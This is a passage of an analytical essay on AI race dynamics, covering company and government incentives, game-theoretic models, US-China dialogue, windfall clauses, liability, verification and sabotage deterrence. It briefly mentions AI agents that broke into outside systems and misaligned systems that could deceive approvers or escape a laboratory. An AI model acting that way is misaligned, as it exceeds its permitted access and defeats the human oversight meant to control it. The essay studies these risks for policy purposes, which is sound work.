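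Anthropic's share price rose by about 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish the delay. But the rise does not settle the question, because Amodei also wrote in his essay that Claude, the company's AI model, was helping it replace software from outside suppliers. That news pushed down the shares of several software companies and may have made Anthropic look more valuable.

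Expected regulation is another possible motive. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. A company that expects new rules may prefer to propose milder ones, especially if those rules would also bind its competitors. Critics in the industry accuse Amodei of doing this. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for the richest developers would let those developers write the terms and shut others out.

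Tan predicts that accidents will slow a race when they change what companies stand to gain or lose, and some of these motives are consistent with that. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down because they feared lawsuits, lost recruits or new laws, the slowdown fits his model, because the incidents threatened the companies' own interests. If they slowed down mainly because they feared a disaster that would strike everyone, his model can explain it only if a rival was willing to wait or unable to deploy soon. The public record does not show which fear mattered more, because leaders have strong reasons to describe their decisions in terms of safety.

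Anthropic's decision in January should be more informative. The company has said it will extend the delay if its safety work has not gone well enough, and by then its competitors will have had at least six more weeks to catch up.

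## How governments treat the risk, in exercises and in practice

A government has a reason to race that a company lacks, because it fears what a victorious rival could do to its country. If the first superintelligence let its owner dominate every other state, losing the race would be a national catastrophe, and a government might accept a large risk of losing control of its own AI to avoid it. That gamble would make much less sense if the loser could still defend itself and catch up.

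### The dispute over decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. In November 2024, a commission proposed an American AGI project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" the technology. In July 2025, the Trump administration put the words "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan.

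*Against racing to AGI* identifies four assumptions behind this position: that AGI is feasible soon; that a country gains a "decisive strategic advantage" if it controls AGI and its rivals do not; that a country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage; and that at least one other country is racing or soon will be. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 as a lead large enough for complete world domination.

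The winner of an AI race would supposedly achieve domination through its economy. Large numbers of AI systems would do most of the work, including research, and the resulting wealth and technology would bring military superiority. If AI also sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival could close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring such complete control. Without that control, they point out, the race has no finishing line, just as there is no "GDP race". The country that came second could catch up, and several countries together could resist the winner.

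James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, makes a more detailed case against decisive advantage in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a state able to destroy some of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, even if the invader has AGI and swarms of drones. To escape retaliation, the attacker would need to destroy almost all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, or build a missile defence that worked the first time. It could not rehearse either under realistic conditions. The defender could also use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or choose its response by tossing a coin.

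Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken deterrence for a time and set off a costly effort to restore it. He is more worried that AGI would help small groups make biological weapons or undermine trust within a society.

The weak point in Fearon's argument is his estimate of what a superintelligence could not do. He admits he has no answer if it could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. But Fearon has a good reply to anyone who supposes it could do almost anything. Nobody could trust even their own government with such powers, so stopping all work on the technology would make more sense than racing for it. Advocates of racing must then defend a narrower claim, that the system would be strong enough to defeat a nuclear power but limited enough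 for its owner's political institutions to restrain.

If Fearon is right, a rival's safe win is less terrible than many governments assume, which raises the value of a safe loss, L, and so lowers the trust that mutual restraint requires. His argument has little bearing on loss of control, because nuclear weapons deter a government by threatening its cities, and a misaligned system has no cities to lose. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten global security as agents in their own right.

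A government acts on what it believes it would gain by winning the race, and that belief may be wrong. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming first strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike was technically impossible. Likewise, an exaggerated belief in decisive advantage would be enough to make a government in an AI race accept risks that Fearon considers pointless.

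### Whether speed could make the race safer

Some advocates of racing argue that speed would also reduce the danger. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a lead and later give up part of it to spend more time on safety. In several of the models, an actor well ahead can take more precautions. But a government has to be willing to give up part of its lead, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration is. Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would not attack before the United States finished.

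Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they also present the argument that slower AI development would slow safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and to use as assistants. Neither this argument nor Bostrom's case for a late pause is a reason to replace those systems before researchers have had time to learn from them.

In her chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps focuses on war rather than misalignment. She argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were uncertain about each other's capabilities and intentions, which contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress lies in code and data that outsiders cannot count. A quicker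 and more open transition would shorten this period of uncertainty.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret a blockade or new sanctions. If both sides used similar methods, they might at least agree on the likely consequences. She accepts that such systems would sometimes make errors, which could build up over a long chain of decisions.

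Her case depends on openness, which racing tends to reduce. She assumes that governments and leading companies can see one another's test results and the scale of their training, but she acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Openness can also raise the risk. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states that learn they are evenly matched both cut their precautions if the race is decisive enough.

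Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger. By 2025, companies described outside safety tests lasting from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that the change is partly due to companies' growing experience with testing. He thinks competition also contributed, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

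Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how much time is left. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, the ambiguous period is already short and there is little to gain from shortening it further. Most of the benefit Kreps describes comes from openness. Tracking computing power and energy use, as she suggests, would reduce guesswork at any pace of development.

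### People playing the part of governments

Researchers cannot watch a president choose between losing an AI race and risking a disaster, so they have asked other people to play the role. In one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies while AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

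The facilitators saw races destabilise the simulated world and thought international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These are the facilitators' impressions, and the exercise had no comparison group. Since the designers decide how AI advances and what makes it dangerous, the games cannot show how likely a real race is to end in disaster.

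RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises start later, with participants playing senior American officials who have to respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI. The exercises can expose practical gaps, such as an agency with no authority to act or a foreign government that nobody knows how to reach. They are less suited to measuring how much risk officials would have accepted beforehand, because the crisis has already begun.

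Laboratory experiments offer more control but smaller stakes. The race experiment with 338 players described earlier did not test how people respond to a shared disaster, because unsafe players risked only their own payoffs.

A closer test would let one player's unsafe win wipe out both players' earnings. Researchers could then vary the size of the loss and how certain each player is that the other will continue. If Tan is right, a larger shared loss should make no difference to players who are sure their rival will continue, but should restrain players who think the rival might stop. But participants would still be risking only a small payment, and prospect theory gives some reason to expect people to behave differently when they feel they are already losing.

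Another limitation of role-play as evidence about leaders is that a facilitator can tell players that the risk is 20 per cent, or build it into the rules, but a real president has to decide whom to believe. Players also know the game is about the dangers of AI, so they are likely to take those dangers more seriously than a busy head of government would. Exercises are therefore better for studying how an agreement might break down than for predicting whether leaders would want one.

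### The American record

Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Three months later, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

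President Trump has talked more about winning than about the consequences of losing. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States will stay ahead of China and everyone else. In September 2026, after several companies' AI agents had broken into outside systems, he said a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

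At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he also mentioned "some bad elements" and said "we have to be careful". He still opposed any form of "globalist regulation". His administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he may not have been talking about systems far more capable than people.

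The administration's actions have been less consistent than its statements. Rendall and colleagues report that in early 2025 its cost-cutting department targeted all recently hired federal employees, which meant dismissing most of those who worked on AI, including on safety. That fits a government that gives little weight to loss of control. But the administration also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if it sees the race as one for survival. On 16 November it tightened controls again, restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers.

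On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its own rules, but none of these provisions sets a level of risk at which the company must stop.

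Not everyone in the American government shares the president's position. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to a Meta executive's warning in November by calling on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Proposals like hers show that some American politicians would accept a halt, but they do not set the country's policy.

### The Chinese record

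Chinese leaders refer to loss of control more directly, although in general terms. Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Xi did not say how likely he thought a loss of control was, or what China would give up to prevent one.

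Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear intent on racing the United States to superintelligence. They find little sign of it in China's public statements or behaviour, and they do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race was constructed and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. Some of them may believe it, but technology companies also gain from it when they lobby against regulation.

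China's chip purchases are ambiguous evidence of how urgently it wants to build superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia processor it can buy with an export licence. A government desperate to build superintelligence first might buy every chip it could get. But Bessent said China was trying to build up its own chip industry, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, which would also make sense for a country preparing for a long contest in which its rival could cut off supplies at any time.

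China is competing in other ways. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its opponents. Such competition can be dangerous, but it isn't necessarily a race to superintelligence. A country can want better weapons and more productive factories without believing that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world.

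The evidence that China is not racing comes mainly from its public actions, so it cannot rule out a secret programme, although a very large one would be hard to hide. It is easier to imagine China changing its policy, and Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to join one.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced a channel for communicating about incidents and further talks on the risks and benefits of AI.

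The two governments described the agreement in slightly different words. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The American side applies that term to all AI, so the name does not commit either government to discuss how much risk of losing control is acceptable.

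On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

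The missing details matter because a government may have reasons to stay silent. If it reports an accident, its rival learns that its systems are less safe than they looked. In Tan's model, this gives the rival a larger "saviour premium" and so a stronger reason to deploy first. Even if governments did report accidents through the channel, the stag hunt models suggest that restraint depends on different information, namely whether the other side is still building.

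The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

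*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, notes that China's account named no limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of decision, but neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

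A strict rule of this kind could stop an army from letting a machine decide to start a war, but a misaligned system could still deceive the person who gives the approval, or escape from a company's laboratory, where no military decision is involved.

China and the United States then confirmed that their next exchange would take place on the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The report covers only the preparations. So far the dialogue is evidence that both governments consider AI risky enough to discuss, but it has not slowed either of them.

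### Disbelief and acceptance

A government that races may think the risk is negligible or serious, and its decision to build does not show which. The essay's model from the section on restraint can show how different leaders would make the same choice. All three leaders below value a safe win (V) at 10 and a safe loss (L) at −10, but they differ in their own-system risk (q) and disaster cost (D).

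| | Thinks disaster unlikely (q = 1%, D = 90) | Fears disaster (q = 20%, D = 90) | Accepts the gamble (q = 20%, D = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from building if the rival builds | 9.9 | 8 | 8 |
| Gain from building if the rival holds back | 9 | −10 | 6 |
| Gain from an enforced halt instead of a race | 0.9 | 18 | 2 |

If the rival is sure to build, all three leaders build too, and their reasons are about equally strong. Their choices differ once a halt becomes possible. The leader who fears disaster would stop if the rival did, and would concede a lot to get an agreement that both sides could enforce. The other two would break an unenforced agreement and would concede much less to get an enforced one.

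New evidence can distinguish the first leader, who thinks disaster unlikely, from the third, who accepts the gamble. If an accident persuaded the first that the risk was really 20 per cent, that leader would want a halt, as the second does. The third already believes the risk is 20 per cent and would keep building alone until it passed 50 per cent.

Vance's answer to Douthat sounds like that of the leader who fears disaster. He did not dismiss the idea that AI could get out of control, and he hesitated to pause because China might carry on. If the whole administration thought this way, we would expect it to look hard for limits that would also bind China. Instead, Trump has rejected international regulation in general, and says he avoids guardrails to preserve American leadership.

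The evidence therefore suggests that Trump is more likely to think the risk is low than to fear a disaster and feel forced to race. His description of the technology as "almost completely good" and his refusal to change course after the incidents of 2026 also support this reading. However, he may expect China to cheat on any agreement, or sound more confident in public than he is in private. A leader willing to take a large gamble could also have made most of the same decisions, but would have had less reason to dismiss safety staff, whose work costs little compared with the potential gain.

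Bessent's dialogue suggests that some officials take the danger more seriously than the president does in his speeches. But the dialogue requires so little sacrifice that even a government that put the risk at 1 per cent could justify it. An American offer to slow down on terms that inspectors could verify would be a stronger sign of fear.

China's record does not fit well with either accepting a high risk or dismissing it completely. Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control, and there is little public evidence that his government is gambling on superintelligence. But it is easier for the country that is behind to call for restraint, since a joint slowdown would hold back its rival more. Xi's statements would be more convincing if China kept to them after catching up.

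China may also be holding back because its leaders doubt that superintelligence will arrive, or that it would matter much if it did. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers anywhere are likely to dismiss a technology they have never seen as science fiction. A leader who does so sees little to fear from the system, little to gain from building it first, and no reason to start a war to stop a rival from building it. Disbelief keeps a country out of the race only while it lasts. If a breakthrough convinced China's leaders that superintelligence was possible, they might come to believe in the benefits of winning the race before they believed in the danger.

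## Measures that would change the calculation

Whether an actor races depends on V, L, D and q, and on what it expects its rival to do. A measure can slow a race only by changing at least one of these.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits they make from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits fairly. As described earlier, it could also make a race safer by reducing enmity.

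Bova and colleagues add the clause to the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives away a share p of the prize. "Donation enmity", g, measures how bad it is for a firm that the money goes to the agreed causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as disaster). The firms then choose their precautions as if enmity were:

e(1 − p)/(1 − pg)

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, e is 0.5, the weight of capability (μ) is 2, and g is 0.2. A safe win without a clause is worth 1, and the firms decide whether to sign before they know who is ahead.

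| Share pledged | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 |

A full pledge, in which both firms promise to give everything away, is best for both because the winner is then no better off than the loser, so neither has a reason to take risks. The pledge benefits the firms as long as g is below 0.42. With five firms the race is more dangerous, and the limit rises to 0.67. Firms would then sign the pledge even if they disliked the causes it supports more than a rival's victory.

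A smaller pledge can be enough once the firms know who is ahead. In the earlier example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.6. If g is 0.2, pledging 45 per cent of the prize leads it to take every precaution, and its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.91. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed early would rarely want to leave.

That conclusion is too optimistic. A firm with a large enough lead would take every precaution anyway, so under the clause it would give up part of its prize and gain nothing. In the two-firm example, the leader has such a lead in 56 per cent of races. When Bova and colleagues compare early and late clauses, they still count such leaders as willing to sign if g is 0.5 or less.

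The clause could take effect only once every competitor had joined, so that firms would not wait for others to sign. Enforcing it is harder, since a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. The model also assumes that the prize can be divided. Profits can be, but a share of a rival's profits would do little to reassure a government that fears being dominated by that rival.

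Tan works out how large a share the follower must receive before neither actor wants to deploy too early. If S is that share and I is the leader's investment, the condition is:

S = qD/(I + 2qD)

With I at 1, the follower needs the following shares:

| Own-system risk (q) | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 45% |
| 40% | 44% | 49% |

At this share, three prizes are equal: the prize at which an actor wants to deploy first, the prize at which it expects to break even, and the prize at which both actors together break even. With q at 40 per cent and D at 10, all three are 15. There is no longer a suicide region, in which an actor deploys even though it expects to lose.

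The required share is always less than one half. But as the race becomes more dangerous, the actors must agree on a split closer to equal, and they may not agree on q or D. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because delayed benefits are recoverable and extinction is not. However, at one half or more, neither actor has a reason to deploy first, so each might wait for the other to build.

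### Making the builder pay

A loss that falls only on the builder does not cancel out when an actor compares leading with following. Tan therefore proposes a private liability of 2D.

The builder's liability has to cover both actors' losses, not only D, the harm to its rival. The builder would suffer its own loss as a follower too, so that loss gives it no reason to let the rival go first. In the example with D at 10, a liability of 20 raises the prize at which an actor wants to deploy first from 1.67 to 15, which is also the point at which the two actors together break even. Including harm to bystanders would require a larger liability.

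Tan says that this eliminates the suicide region, but that is true only if the region is measured by the two actors' combined welfare. At a prize of 15, the builder still expects to lose 4 after counting the liability. It deploys because it would also expect to lose 4 by following. Prize-sharing raises both expected payoffs to zero.

Tan proposes that builders put up the money beforehand, because nobody can collect a debt after extinction. A builder would place it in a catastrophe bond or in an escrow account held by an independent custodian. The builder would forfeit the money if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

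Tan's equation does not match this design, because it charges the builder only if disaster strikes. If the builder is sure to forfeit the deposit when it deploys without a certificate, the amount needed is 2qD instead of 2D, or 8 instead of 20 in the example. The difference matters most for a disaster that kills everyone, because a builder has no reason to care about a deposit it would lose only after its own death.

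If D were the value of the whole world, no company or state could deposit even 2qD. Tan accepts that his figure of 2D is unattainable and recommends the largest feasible deposit. A liability of 5 in his equation would still raise the threshold from 1.67 to 5. He adds that a builder cannot tell in advance whether a misaligned system would cause a survivable disaster or a final one, so a deposit meant to deter builders from risking the first should also deter them from risking the second.

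This scheme depends mostly on the certificate, because a certified builder forfeits nothing. Suppose that inspectors approve systems with a 5 per cent risk and that D is 100. An actor with a certificate would want to deploy first for any prize above 1.05, although it would need a prize of 6.3 to break even. The external auditors in the White House accord could in principle issue these certificates, but the accord gives nobody the power to confiscate a deposit.

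Liability works better on companies than on states. A government can make a company pay a deposit before it deploys a system, but no authority could make the United States or China do so. Tan also admits that an actor might decide that total dominance is worth the deposit.

### How sure each side must be

Verification leaves the payoffs of a stag hunt as they are and changes what each side believes about the other. The earlier figures for how much trust is enough follow from a general formula, in which t is again the probability that the rival holds back. If the rival does, an actor that builds alone loses:

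a = qD − (1 − q)V

If the rival builds, an actor that builds too does better than one that holds back. With an even chance of winning, its advantage is:

b = (1 − q)(V − L)/2

Holding back is the better choice when ta is larger than (1 − t)b, or:

t > b/(a + b)

Suppose that q is 15 per cent, V is 10, L is −20 and D is 90. Then a is 13.5 − 8.5, or 5, and b is 0.85 × 30/2, or 12.75. The actor must be at least 72 per cent sure of its rival. Other measures change this figure:

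| Change to the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| The winner hands 5 to the loser (V = 5, L = −15) | 48% |
| A builder whose system causes a disaster loses another 20 | 58% |
| Losing becomes no worse than nobody building (L = 0) | 46% |
| The disaster becomes less severe (D = 60) | 96% |

Inspections can give the actor the confidence it lacks. If it starts out 50 per cent sure that its rival has no secret project, a clean report is enough when inspectors would have had at least a 61 per cent chance of finding one. If it starts out only 20 per cent sure, they need a 90 per cent chance. Both figures assume that inspectors never accuse an honest rival. Imperfect verification can therefore be enough, but it has to be better when the two sides trust each other less.

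Below the break-even probability, q\*, trust alone is not enough, but verification can still help if it reveals cheating early enough for the other side to respond. In the earlier example, with q at 5 per cent and L at −10, building alone is worth 5 and racing is worth −4.5. If discovery turns secret building into an open race on equal terms, cheating has a negative expected value once the chance of discovery passes 53 per cent.

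Tan suggests monitoring computing power through the hardware itself, mandating audits by independent third parties, and requiring interpretability, the ability to understand how a system arrives at its outputs. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which inspectors can measure. They would find it much harder to detect a better algorithm that needs fewer chips. They would also have little time to react if a country had already trained a dangerous system and only had to switch it on.

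Monitoring can set off the race it is meant to prevent, because an actor that learns a rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system rather than lose. Tan calls this "breakout" instability and recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that the actor has less to fear from losing. His liability scheme also depends on verification, because a builder forfeits its deposit only if someone can check whether its system has a certificate.

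### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might also offer a laggard an incentive to drop out. In a preliminary 2022 draft, Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue the most dangerous technology.

In the model, two states build up ordinary AI knowledge until one makes a breakthrough to "transformative AI". Every period of research has a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something new, it passes one older discovery to the other state, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

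If the laggard copies the leader's technology instead of developing its own, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because the laggard copies only what the leader has already tested.

The range of gaps in which the pact holds can be narrow. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, where winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4, the pact holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the gap is three or more, the leader prefers to share nothing because it expects to win anyway.

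Raising the stakes can make a deal easier, because it gives the leader more reason to fear a race. If the harm from losing is only 1 in the same example, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would not offer one. If the value of ordinary AI is low enough, a laggard that is far behind gives up without being paid, and if it is very high, no deal is possible at any gap.

Paying a laggard not to race sometimes works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays cash, its lead keeps growing until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it loses its chance, so the leader may never offer the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks the deal.

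The pact does not require either side to have perfect information. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but the pact still holds under some conditions, for instance if the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule.

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a precedent. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build a bomb, but only nine have. In 1966, the American and Soviet negotiators had agreed on little more than a ban on spreading weapons. They added the promise to share civilian technology after other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable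 of building a bomb within a decade.

It is unclear whether the exchange explains the treaty's success. Alliances also discouraged countries from building weapons, and Stafford and Trager cite the scholar Dane Swango, who denies that the treaty was a trade of this kind. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one also found that joining the treaty makes this less likely.

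The pact has a more basic limitation when the risk is loss of control, because the leader keeps building. In the model, accidents happen during research, and the breakthrough brings only a winner and a loser. If the finished system might escape control, the pact removes one of the two builders and gives the other more time for precautions, but everyone is still exposed to the risk from the leader's system. The laggard must also accept certain defeat, and a government that expected the winner to dominate it would need a great deal of technology in return.

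### Threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterring states from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects. As *Superintelligence Strategy* in the AI Safety Newsletter summarises their reasoning, a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control or loses it, so the rivals have good reason to disrupt the project, for example with cyberattacks. The three argue that if every state expects such disruption, none will bid for dominance. They call the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

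Sabotage harms only the racer, so the harm does not cancel out. In the example with q at 5 per cent, building alone is worth 5. If a successful attack would stop the project and leave the builder with a loss of 10, a one-in-three chance of one is enough to make building unattractive.

The threat works only if the rival would carry it out. In the same example, a rival expects −14 if it lets the builder finish and −4.5 if it joins the race. An attack with an even chance of success would improve the −14 to −7, before counting any losses from the attack itself, so a rival that can compete would rather race. Sabotage makes more sense for a state too far behind to race, but only if its expected losses from attacking are below 7. If war would be as bad as loss of control, at −90, a chance of war above 8 per cent would deter it.

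A larger shared disaster makes the rival's threat to attack more credible, because the rival gains more by stopping the builder. If D doubles to 180, an attack is worthwhile for the rival as long as it expects to lose no more than 9.25 by attacking, up from 7.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could carry out the threat. He argues that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack, and no intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical of the proposal.

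Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Each would watch the other's laboratories with growing suspicion, and a misreading could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue again that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, and governments should make them less dangerous. Steps listed in the AI Safety Newsletter include clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres away from cities.

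Those steps answer part of Mazarr's criticism. Agreed rules could define what would provoke an attack, and remote data centres would reduce the number of people killed. Covert sabotage could also spoil a training run without destroying hundreds of buildings. But this might only delay the project, and it would deter nobody if the builder mistook it for an ordinary technical failure.

How quickly superintelligence arrives matters to both sides of this dispute. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, in which case no single advance would justify a war. If it came suddenly, a rival would have more reason to attack but less time to notice the danger. In either case, it is hard to see when a government would order an attack.

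### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race to AGI, in which states expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, poses serious risks to American national security. Their RAND paper recommends making American AI infrastructure more resilient and developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whichever course AI takes, and to leave decision-makers with as many options as possible afterwards. It does not try to reach AGI first or to limit the pace of progress.

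Mazarr proposes a similar alternative to MAIM, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also spread out and protect its data centres and prepare its society for AI-related attacks and accidents. He also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it does not fall far behind.

This approach mainly raises L, the value of a safe loss. A country that can defend itself has less to fear from coming second, so it needs less confidence in its rival before it holds back. In the example above, raising L from −20 to 0 lowers the confidence needed from 72 to 46 per cent. Unlike a windfall clause, these defences do not depend on a winner keeping its promises. But they also make sabotage harder, so a government cannot rely on MAIM if all sides have well-protected data centres.

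Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects accidents to be a normal part of widespread AI use and argues that even a modest advantage in coping with them could grow into a decisive competitive one. This gives governments a selfish reason to prepare, which may appeal to leaders who care more about winning than about avoiding disaster.

Resilience offers much less protection against a superintelligent system that has escaped control, since defences designed for a rival's weapons may not stop it. Defences that did make such a disaster less severe would also weaken the reason for restraint. In the example, reducing D from 90 to 60 raises the confidence needed from 72 to 96 per cent. At a D of 50, the break-even probability is 17 per cent, above the actor's own-system risk of 15 per cent, so the actor would build even if it were certain that its rival would not.
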